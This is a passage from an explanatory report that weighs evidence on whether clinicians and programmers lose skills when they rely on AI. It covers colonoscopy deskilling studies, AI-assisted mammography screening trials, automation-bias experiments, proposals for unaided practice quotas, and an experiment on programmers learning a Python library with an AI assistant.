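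Detection of the most dangerous growths showed no decline. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before AI and 0.063 afterwards. They found cancer in six of the 795 earlier examinations and eight of the 648 later ones. The average number of adenomas of all kinds fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, which could be due to chance. These results suggest that the doctors were mainly missing less advanced growths. But advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a fall of almost half in their detection.

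### Nearly half the examinations were still unaided

The study included 1,382 examinations from after the software arrived, 734 with AI and 648 (47%) without. If the decline is real and AI caused it, that much unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. A quota for unaided examinations would probably be much lower than 47%.

The Polish colonoscopy study poses a problem for the claim that reviewing a system's output preserves people's skills. The doctors examined every patient themselves, with or without the software. If their unaided performance still got worse, keeping a person in the loop is not enough to protect a skill. If it did not, the study would still be weak evidence for required review, because the doctors kept doing the work rather than only reviewing it.

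Doctors also found adenomas less often with the software on than before it arrived, in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%) compared with 28.4%. The difference could be chance, since the adjusted odds ratio was 0.80 with a confidence interval from 0.63 to 1.02. It is still surprising because software that helps doctors find adenomas should have raised the rate.

Deskilling could explain it. If doctors had begun to inspect the bowel less thoroughly, the camera would have shown less of the lining, and the software cannot mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. Something unrelated to skill, such as a change in the patients, the workload or the way the centres worked, could also have lowered detection on all days. The software may then have been helping as usual, but with patients who had fewer adenomas.

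Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that randomised trials may overestimate the benefit of AI. The trials usually compare AI with unaided examinations, and some of the doctors doing the unaided ones may have been using AI on other patients, which could have made them worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this conclusion is hard to support without checking whether those doctors in each trial had used AI before.

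### How the centres assigned examinations

The software switched on and off automatically by date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. The screening trial randomly assigned its participants, by date, to examinations with or without the software. But Budzyń and colleagues analysed diagnostic examinations, such as those of patients with symptoms or earlier polyps, and these patients got whichever setting applied that day. Zhou points out that the paper does not make clear whether all the patients examined without the software after its introduction had been randomised.

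Assigning the software by date stopped doctors from saving it for difficult patients, which makes the comparison between AI days and unaided days in the same winter more trustworthy. It doesn't strengthen the study's main comparison, between unaided examinations in the autumn and in the winter. The study did not randomise patients between those periods, and it had no centres without AI to show what would have happened anyway.

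### What else changed that winter

The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that this increase may have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. He adds that clinics often change how they work when they adopt new technology, and that the study did not measure such changes.

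Budzyń and colleagues attributed the increase in diagnostic examinations to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres examine more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The extra examinations may largely have replaced screening examinations that the study did not count, which weakens the objection about workload. However, people who had been on a waiting list may have differed from those the centres examined in the autumn, so the concern about patients is stronger.

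The adjustments can only partly deal with this. The centres had not recorded why 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones were examined. The median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower detection. The model distinguished only between patients under 60 and those aged 60 or over, so it treated a 61-year-old and a 75-year-old as the same age. However, the later group included more men (45% against 38%), which would raise detection because men tend to have more adenomas.

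Zhou also notes that the study lacked data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. Doctors see less when they hurry this inspection. If withdrawal times fell on unaided days, the doctors may have been rushing, either because they were busy or because they had become less careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

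In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study and a reply. In a letter with the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that the result was no reason to retreat from AI. They recommended that doctors regularly practise with the software off and that their results with and without it be monitored separately. In the reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Mori described the study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to find out whether the effect is genuine.

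Others have been less cautious. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quotes a comment that called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". In July 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reported that evidence suggested deskilling had started in medicine and other fields. That evidence is thin for clinicians' unaided performance. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

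### Three years in Yokohama

The longest test so far took place at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, which installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed the results from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched patients on characteristics that affect detection, such as age and sex, which left 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

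Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived continued to improve without it, while the others showed no significant change. *Impact of Computer-Aided Detection on Endoscopists' Learning Curve for Adenoma Detection* (Misawa, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract on the same study, gives overall adenoma detection rates of 40.5% with AI and 32.4% without.

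The researchers tracked each doctor's performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that moves one way when she finds an adenoma and the other way when she does not. They plotted it in blocks of 50 examinations against lines marking acceptable and unacceptable performance. This can reveal a lasting drift, but a doctor might get slightly worse without crossing a line. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

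The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the research team included developers of the software. It also mistakenly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 endoscopists in the Polish study were experienced.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, pointed out that in the Japanese data, doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors from serious growths with trivial ones. Another explanation is that the rooms with and without AI received different patients despite the matching. An invasive cancer is usually harder to overlook than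 a tiny polyp, so it would be odd if the software's on-screen boxes caused doctors to miss half of the cancers.

### A repeat test in Norway

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 followed 13 endoscopists at three clinics before, during and after a period of using AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The researchers analysed 5,013 examinations and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

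| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A small loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely in this group. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on, but showed no clear benefit afterwards once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, so they apparently learned little from it. The result for this group is uncertain because three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

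Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians worked unaided after the software had been permanently removed. The experienced Norwegians' final examinations took place, on average, about four months after their AI-assisted ones. A loss that appears while doctors are using AI and disappears soon after they stop could show up in Poland and not in Norway.

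The Japanese results make this explanation less convincing. Doctors in Yokohama also worked both with and without AI, for three years, and their unaided detection did not fall. If switching between the two were enough to cause a 6-point drop, a similar drop should probably have appeared there too, unless general improvement hid it.

The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real effect. It did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish decline seems to have been mainly in less advanced growths. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

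Mori co-authored the Polish, Japanese and Norwegian studies, so the disagreement is not between rival research groups. The three studies used different software, patients and measures, and none randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

A much larger American study did have a comparison group. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that a randomised roll-out gave detection software to 42 veterans' health facilities and left 97 without it. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers did not test doctors with the software off, and lead author Jason Dominitz says deskilling remains an open question. But the rise makes the Polish figure of 25.3% with AI look more unusual, which is some reason to suspect that the patients or working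 conditions in Poland had changed.

### Loss of skill or change of habit

If the Polish decline was real and AI caused it, the doctors might have lost some of their ability to recognise an adenoma, so that they could look straight at a flat one and take it for normal lining. That loss of skill would probably take practice to repair. Or they might still have been able to recognise adenomas but no longer looked in the right place or as hard, a change of habit that might reverse within days.

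An insurance adjuster could develop the same kind of habit. If her software highlighted suspicious receipts, she might stop reading the others. If the software were then taken away, she would still recognize a forged receipt if she studied it, but she might not look at the page it was on.

Most of the proposed explanations for the Polish results are changes in doctors' habits, including where they look. In a letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, and the endoscopists mistook normal lining for polyps more often. The review *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy* reports that experienced doctors, and those who find more polyps, look more towards the edges of the picture. A doctor who got into the habit of looking mainly at the middle could therefore miss polyps.

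Troya and colleagues measured the narrower gaze with the software on, so their experiment does not show that it persists once the software is off. If it persists, it may be easy to correct. According to GastroAGI's *EYE-SIGHT Trial*, doctors in a randomised trial found more adenomas when they got live feedback on where they were looking.

Levartovsky and Kopylov infer that doctors using AI stop searching systematically and wait for its marker, which doesn't appear when they work without AI. In an experienced doctor, this waiting is also a habit, but a trainee who has always waited for the marker may never have learned to search systematically, a problem called never-skilling.

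Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. That would mean they make less effort, and they might try harder as soon as they felt that finding the polyp depended on them. But the Polish doctors could see that the software was off, since no boxes appeared on the screen. If lack of effort caused the decline, knowing that they were working without AI was not enough to correct it.

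van de Sande and colleagues describe a process that could become a true loss of skill. When software reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. An endoscopist might spend less effort on scanning every frame and more on exposing hidden folds of the bowel. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software is missing or wrong. It should also bring some improvement elsewhere, however, and the Polish figures show little sign of one, since detection with AI was below the earlier rate too.

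It is also uncertain how much the Polish doctors relied on the software. Barkun and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that those early in their careers tended to respond to every alert. Those in mid-career used the software as a safety net, and most of those late in their careers found it distracting and stopped using it. The Polish doctors' long experience would place many of them in the late-career group. They could not choose which days the software was on, but they could have ignored its alerts.

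The timing makes a change of habit a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. Osmani doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. The 2025 meta-analysis of procedural skills supports him, because it found that accuracy faded over months even without practice. The Polish doctors had far more experience and were still working unaided almost half the time.

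If the software failed one morning, patients examined that day would face the same risk of a missed adenoma whether their doctor had forgotten how to recognise one or had got into the habit of not looking properly. The difference would matter more if the software were withdrawn permanently, because doctors might drop the habit within a few weeks, while a lost skill could require retraining.

Researchers could distinguish lost skill from changed habits by asking doctors to find polyps in recorded examinations without AI, telling them beforehand that polyps were present. Only doctors who had lost the skill should do worse than before. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with AI in some periods and without it in others, in random order. Such a trial would need many examinations per doctor. If it also recorded withdrawal time and tracked detection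 weekly after the AI was switched off, it could show whether a decline lasted and how quickly doctors recovered.

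## Breast screening: judging first, and minimum numbers of cases

Breast screening is a good place to study independent-first review. A mammogram is a still X-ray of the breast, so a screening service can choose whether the radiologist sees the AI's opinion before or after she forms her own. In colonoscopy, by contrast, detection software draws its boxes while the doctor is still searching. Many countries also require radiologists to read a minimum number of mammograms, a rule that resembles an unaided quota.

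### Two readers for every woman

Most European countries use double reading, according to *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. Two radiologists each examine a woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. In Germany they read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first one decided.

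*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. But double reading takes twice as many readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

AI can replace one of the two readers in this arrangement. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that in a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, AI with one radiologist did about as well as two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists in that study could not see the AI's results while reading. AI can also be a third reader that sends extra cases to the consensus meeting. Other services use AI to sort mammograms by risk, or to warn a radiologist who has just called a suspicious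 mammogram normal.

| Design | Human readings per woman | What the radiologist knows while reading |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading without AI | 2 | Nothing from AI |
| AI as third reader | 2 | Nothing from AI |
| AI replaces one reader | 1 | Nothing from AI, if the service hides its result |
| Sorting by risk (MASAI, Sweden) | 1, or 2 if the risk is high | The AI's risk score |
| Warning after a normal reading (PRAIM, Germany) | 2 | Whether the AI has tagged the case as normal |

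Replacing one of the two readers with AI removes half the readings, and the remaining readings can all be done without the AI's help. Using AI to sort mammograms by risk removes nearly as many, but the radiologist then knows the AI's score for every mammogram she still reads.

### Sorting by risk in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to either double reading without AI or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI procedure, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the 7.2% of examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas. These marks were hidden until radiologists turned them on, which they were instructed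 to do at the end of their reading.

Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and gave false alarms to almost the same share of healthy women (1.5% compared with 1.4%). They did 44% fewer readings (61,248 instead of 109,692), counting those at consensus meetings.

The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a normal result. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. AI may therefore not have reduced interval cancers, but the result rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both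 methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

These results are weak evidence of what happens to radiologists who always work with AI, because the radiologists in MASAI kept doing some readings without it. Before each session they rolled a die, which gave them an even chance of reading with or without AI. About 64% of all the readings in the trial were unaided.

The published figures allow a rough check for deskilling. Radiologists working without AI found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,024 women in their group. Subtracting these from the final totals leaves about 4.6 per 1,000 among the remaining 12,848 women, and chance could easily explain the drop. But the trial recruited for only 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time.

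### A warning after a normal reading in Germany

The German study, PRAIM, kept both readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For about 1.5%, it prepared a warning, called the safety net, which appeared only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the warning.

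Among the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the AI, the software found 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for a warning and showed the warning in 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their judgement in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all the cancers found in this group. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations the software had tagged as normal.

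After statistical adjustment, radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about equally common. The evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI viewer to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but only random assignment would have prevented the problem. The research team included staff of Vara, which makes the AI software.

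By my count from the published totals, radiologists did about 60% of PRAIM's first and second readings outside the AI viewer. Radiologists who had seen the worklist knew which examinations the software had tagged, so not all of these readings were independent of it.

Radiologists using the AI viewer spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those without a tag or warning, and 99 seconds on those the AI rated suspicious enough for a warning. Sixteen seconds may be enough for an experienced reader to clear an obviously healthy breast, or it may mean that readers were accepting the tag with little checking. PRAIM could not measure reading times without AI, so it can't show whether the tag made radiologists hurry.

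Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged as normal. The workload would fall by 57%, and detection would still be about 17% higher than without AI. But radiologists would no longer see most of the mammograms their service takes.

### A different mix of practice cases

Sorting by risk changes which mammograms a radiologist sees as well as how many. Lång and colleagues report that among the first 80,000 women in MASAI, radiologists found 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with risk scores of 1 to 7, 4.7 per 1,000 with scores of 8 or 9, and 72.3 per 1,000 with a score of 10. At these rates, a radiologist would find one cancer in about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, compared with one in 14 with a score of 10.

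Two radiologists still looked at most of the cancers, because most had a score of 10. Leaving aside consensus meetings, about 450 of the roughly 43,000 readings with AI were of a cancer that the screening detected, compared with about 400 of 80,000 under double reading. As a group, the radiologists using AI therefore saw about as many cancers as under double reading and roughly half as many normal mammograms.

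Reading a pile full of suspicious cases could, like a simulator, give radiologists good practice at rare cases. But they also have to recognise the many forms a healthy breast can take. Someone used to such a pile might recall too many healthy women if the AI became unavailable and only one case in 200 was cancer again.

She would also lose the score as a guide to how alert to be. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence readers so that they would raise fewer false alarms in low-risk cases and miss fewer cancers in high-risk ones. Nobody has tested how well radiologists readjust to reading without the score.

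### Read, record, reveal, reconcile

Full independent-first review has four steps.

1. **Read.** The radiologist examines the images with the AI's scores, tags and marks hidden. Neither MASAI nor PRAIM quite did this, because MASAI showed the risk score and PRAIM showed the normal tags. Even a missing tag is a hint that something may be wrong.
2. **Record.** She enters her decision and marks any suspicious area, and the system saves the entry so that she can't change it later. If she only has to look first, as in MASAI, she may turn on the marks before she has made up her mind.
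3. **Reveal.** The software shows its opinion. It can do this every time, or only when it disagrees. PRAIM showed its warning for fewer than 1% of the women in the AI group, so it rarely interrupted anyone.
4. **Reconcile.** She keeps her decision, changes it or asks a colleague. Both her first judgement and the final one stay on file, and a biopsy or later screening may show which was right.

An insurance adjuster would follow the same steps with the ruined kitchen floor. She might record her own estimate of $8,100 before seeing the software's $6,200, then have to find out why the two differ. She will have priced the floor herself, whichever figure she approves.

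### What experiments show about going first

Radiologists who see the AI's answer as they read can make serious mistakes by following it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

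| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Part of the gap could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to grade.

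A newer experiment deals with that objection by showing the same cases to the same people twice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the work, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers judged 60 cases without AI, and again with it six weeks later. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, compared with 71% when they had read the same cases without AI. Eye tracking showed that they also examined these images slightly less intensively with AI.

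The readers probably had not lost the ability to see those cancers in six weeks. They seem to have had the skill but not used it, which is automation bias rather than deskilling. If they had recorded their own judgement before seeing the AI's output, they would probably have identified many of the cancers they missed.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the order directly, using X-rays of dogs. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 images. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, while the other eight recorded a provisional answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer.

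Those who judged first were less influenced by the AI. When it flagged a finding, they reported it 65% of the time, compared with 71% in the other group. On the findings that experts usually agree about, they were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are small for a study of 19 people. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who judged first and 91% for the others. The AI alone reached 94%.

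In the dog X-ray study, the radiologists who went first revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional answers and kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements with the AI. Radiologists in PRAIM accepted almost half of the warnings. Those warnings were rare and concerned a possible cancer, and accepting one only sent the case to a consensus conference. The dog X-rays involved many minor findings, and the researchers had deliberately chosen images on which experts disagreed.

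Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found more scepticism towards AI. Four radiologists acted as second readers and could see the marks of a first reader, either an AI or a colleague. Their odds of correcting a first reader's mistake were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They also corrected more mistakes when they knew who or what had made the marks (19% against 14%). But final accuracy was lower after a first reading by the AI (81%) than by a colleague (85%), because this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

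So people do not always defer to AI, and the effect of seeing its answer depends on how the answer is presented and how much they trust the AI. This matters less for keeping skills under independent-first review, because the radiologist completes a full unaided reading before seeing the AI's answer.

### What it costs, and whether it lasts

Fogliato and colleagues did not find that judging first took longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the fastest radiologist took little more than a minute and the slowest over six, so a study this small could have missed a real difference.

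In breast screening, most of the extra work would come from hiding the normal tags. PRAIM radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If they spent 67 seconds on every examination, reading would take about a third longer. The actual increase would probably be smaller, since most examinations tagged normal are easy to read.

A service could keep every first reading unaided and still get much of the reduction in reading workload seen in MASAI. The software would sort the examinations without showing the first radiologist the score, and the service would use a second reader only for high-risk cases. No trial has tested this version, and it would lose any accuracy radiologists gained from knowing the score.

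None of these studies shows that independent-first review preserves unaided skill over months. The experiments measured radiologists' performance during the test, with no later follow-up of how they did without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly concludes that existing studies do not show the harm from relying on AI to be either large or lasting.

There is good reason to expect independent-first review to help, because the radiologist does the whole task each time. But the Polish endoscopists also did the whole task, and their unaided detection still seems to have fallen. A radiologist who knows the AI will warn her if she misses something may search less thoroughly, even though the warning comes only after she has finished.

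PRAIM's records could provide a first check, because the software analysed every mammogram, including those that radiologists read without it. Researchers could compare how often radiologists passed highly suspicious examinations as normal with and without the warning. They would have to account for the fact that radiologists chose which viewer to use. A better test would randomly assign radiologists to see the AI's opinion either before or after their own reading. After a year, both groups would read old mammograms with the AI off.

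### Minimum numbers of mammograms

Screening services have long assumed that radiologists need regular practice, but they disagree about how much. US federal regulations (eCFR) require at least 960 examinations in 24 months, an average of 480 a year. In Britain, *Guidance on reporting breast images from home* requires 5,000 a year and calls for services to audit the numbers. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Improving ACRs* reports that most countries require between 2,000 and 5,000, while most Canadian provinces use a benchmark of 1,000.

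The Canadian organisation also says that a minimum of 3,000 has the biggest effect on accuracy. *Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (Cheung, Press and colleagues, 2021) describes a tenfold range between American and European minimums, which suggests that the evidence has not settled the matter. Comparing busy radiologists with less busy ones is a poor way to settle it, because services may give more mammograms to people who are already good at reading them. Screening services set minimums despite this uncertainty, whereas the FAA advised airlines against setting quotas without scientific evidence.

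AI makes these minimums harder to meet, so a rule that protects each radiologist's skill can leave a service with fewer skilled radiologists. Suppose ten British radiologists each do 6,000 readings a year, enough to double-read 30,000 women. If AI removes 44% of the work, the remaining 33,600 readings are enough to keep only six of them above 5,000, and the other four move to different work. If the AI is later withdrawn, the six can do 36,000 readings a year at their old pace, which is 60% of the original workload.

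Screening can tolerate an outage better than most work, though. Six radiologists could still read every woman's mammogram once. A month of single reading for 2,500 women would miss about one cancer that double reading would have found, based on the pooled estimate that Lång and colleagues cite. In a shorter outage, the service could let mammograms wait for a few days, since Swedish women are normally screened only every 18 months to two years.

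### Should a reading with AI count?

These minimums were meant to keep radiologists accurate in their ordinary work. If that work now includes AI, it is reasonable to count readings done with it. But we can't tell from the total number of examinations whether these readings keep a radiologist able to work without AI.

A British radiologist could meet the minimum of 5,000 readings a year by reading only examinations that MASAI's software would score from 1 to 7. She would see about one detectable cancer a year, compared with about 25 in 5,000 unsorted examinations. If the software had also tagged the examinations as normal, she could clear each one in seconds. Judged by the number of readings, she would appear as well practised as a colleague who had read 5,000 unsorted mammograms unaided.

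A quota for unaided readings should therefore count only those that a radiologist recorded before seeing any score, tag or mark. It should also specify the mix of cases, so that radiologists practise both finding cancers and clearing healthy women.

### Proposals for unaided quotas

Several proposals from 2026 would apply the same idea more widely. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) list measures that they attribute to Keren and colleagues: settings without AI, a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before getting access to AI, access in stages, and a rule that people commit to a judgement before consulting AI. Citing Boston Consulting Group, they add that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

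MASAI in effect gave radiologists AI-free sessions, and because these were assigned at random, radiologists could not save the AI for days when they were tired. But screening found 1.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists read the mammograms without AI. A service could avoid most of this loss by running the software overnight and reviewing any disagreements between it and the radiologist before sending out the results. The radiologist would still work a whole session without AI, and the women would still benefit from the software.

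Requiring people to read a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI is meant to prevent never-skilling, where they never learn to do the task themselves. American radiologists already have to read 240 mammograms under direct supervision within six months to qualify, although this rule is not about AI. Such training becomes more important when AI sorts examinations by risk. In the MASAI trial, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and with AI more than 90% of examinations had a single reader. That leaves beginners few chances to read the same ordinary mammograms as an experienced colleague and compare their answers.

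Shell's rule requires less than independent-first review does. An adjuster can frame a problem well, by listing what she needs to know about the floor, its age and the cause of the damage, and still let the software work out the price. She would keep the ability to ask the right questions, but might become unable to price the damage without the software.

None of these proposals includes a tested number of cases. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) also object to applying one fixed rule to a group of trainees, because people differ in which tasks they can already do alone. A radiologist who is good at spotting lumps but often misses tiny calcium deposits would gain little from 500 unaided cases chosen at random.

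Tsim and colleagues instead propose that learners judge, task by task, when to use AI. This requires learners to know their own weaknesses, but in a study the paper cites, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance. Records from independent-first review would be a better guide, because they would show which cancers a radiologist had missed before the AI pointed them out. Her unaided quota could then include more cases of that kind.

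## Programmers who approve code written by AI

In breast screening, the radiologist examines the same mammogram as the AI and can reach her own decision, whereas programmers increasingly start with code that an AI system has already written and approve it before it goes into the product. Singh and colleagues, citing Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, report that AI generated about three-quarters of new code at Google in 2026, up from about half in late 2025, and that engineers approved it.

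An engineer may approve the code after working out what each line does and trying inputs that might break it, or she may approve it just because the automated tests passed. Google's figure does not distinguish between the two.

Google's engineers approve a lot of AI-written code, which is useful practice if approving code keeps people able to write it. Singh and colleagues assume something similar in their mathematical model of how much a firm should involve its workers when AI does the job better. They put deeper review and hands-on work on a single scale of "engagement", where more engagement builds more skill. This simplifies the mathematics, but it assumes that review builds skill, which supporters of required review still need to show.

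### An unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well programmers understood a tool just after using it, with or without AI. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

The 52 participants all had more than a year's experience of Python programming and used the language at least weekly. None had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two pieces of code with it, a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution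 if asked.

Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on what pieces of code did, why they failed and how the library's main ideas worked. Anthropic gives average scores of 50% for people who had used AI and 67% for the others, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). It was widest on finding and explaining errors and narrowest on reading code.

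The assistant saved surprisingly little time. The 26 people who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But all of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors involved concepts the quiz later tested.

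Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of the quiz because small mistakes in wording are easy to correct with a web search or a question to an AI. The quiz therefore measured what a reviewer needs to know, not whether participants could have written a third Trio program alone, as they might have to during an outage. The result is still a problem for anyone who expects engineers to supervise AI on unfamiliar code, because the participants who had worked with AI were worse prepared to find its mistakes.

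It was also hard to get people to work without AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work alone used AI anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings in the second, but about 25% still did. They then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer that requires staff to do a set amount of work without AI may need similar checks, especially if staff are under pressure to finish quickly.

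### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
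| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The two people who questioned the AI's code until they understood it scored an average of 47 points higher than the four who simply took the code, although AI had written it in both cases. Questioning the code resembled careful checking, while simply taking it was close to rubber-stamping. The result is encouraging for supporters of demanding review, but it comes from six people who chose their own approach. The two high scorers may have been more curious, or better programmers to begin with.

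Some participants typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, but this made no notable difference to their scores. Spending more time on the code apparently did not help unless they also thought about it.

The lowest scores came from people who kept asking the AI to find their mistakes. They may have asked so often because they were already struggling. But if having the AI check their work did lower their scores, a rule requiring an engineer's approval has a weakness, because she can ask a second AI whether the first one's code is correct and approve it on that basis.

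### What the experiment shows about experts

Nobody in the experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the results are evidence more about failing to learn a skill (never-skilling) than about losing one (deskilling). The experiment cannot show whether an engineer with ten years of practice would forget how to write programs after a year of approving ones written by AI. Anthropic suggests that AI may speed up work people already know how to do while making it harder for them to learn something new.

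At every level of coding experience, participants who used AI scored lower on average than those who did not. Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

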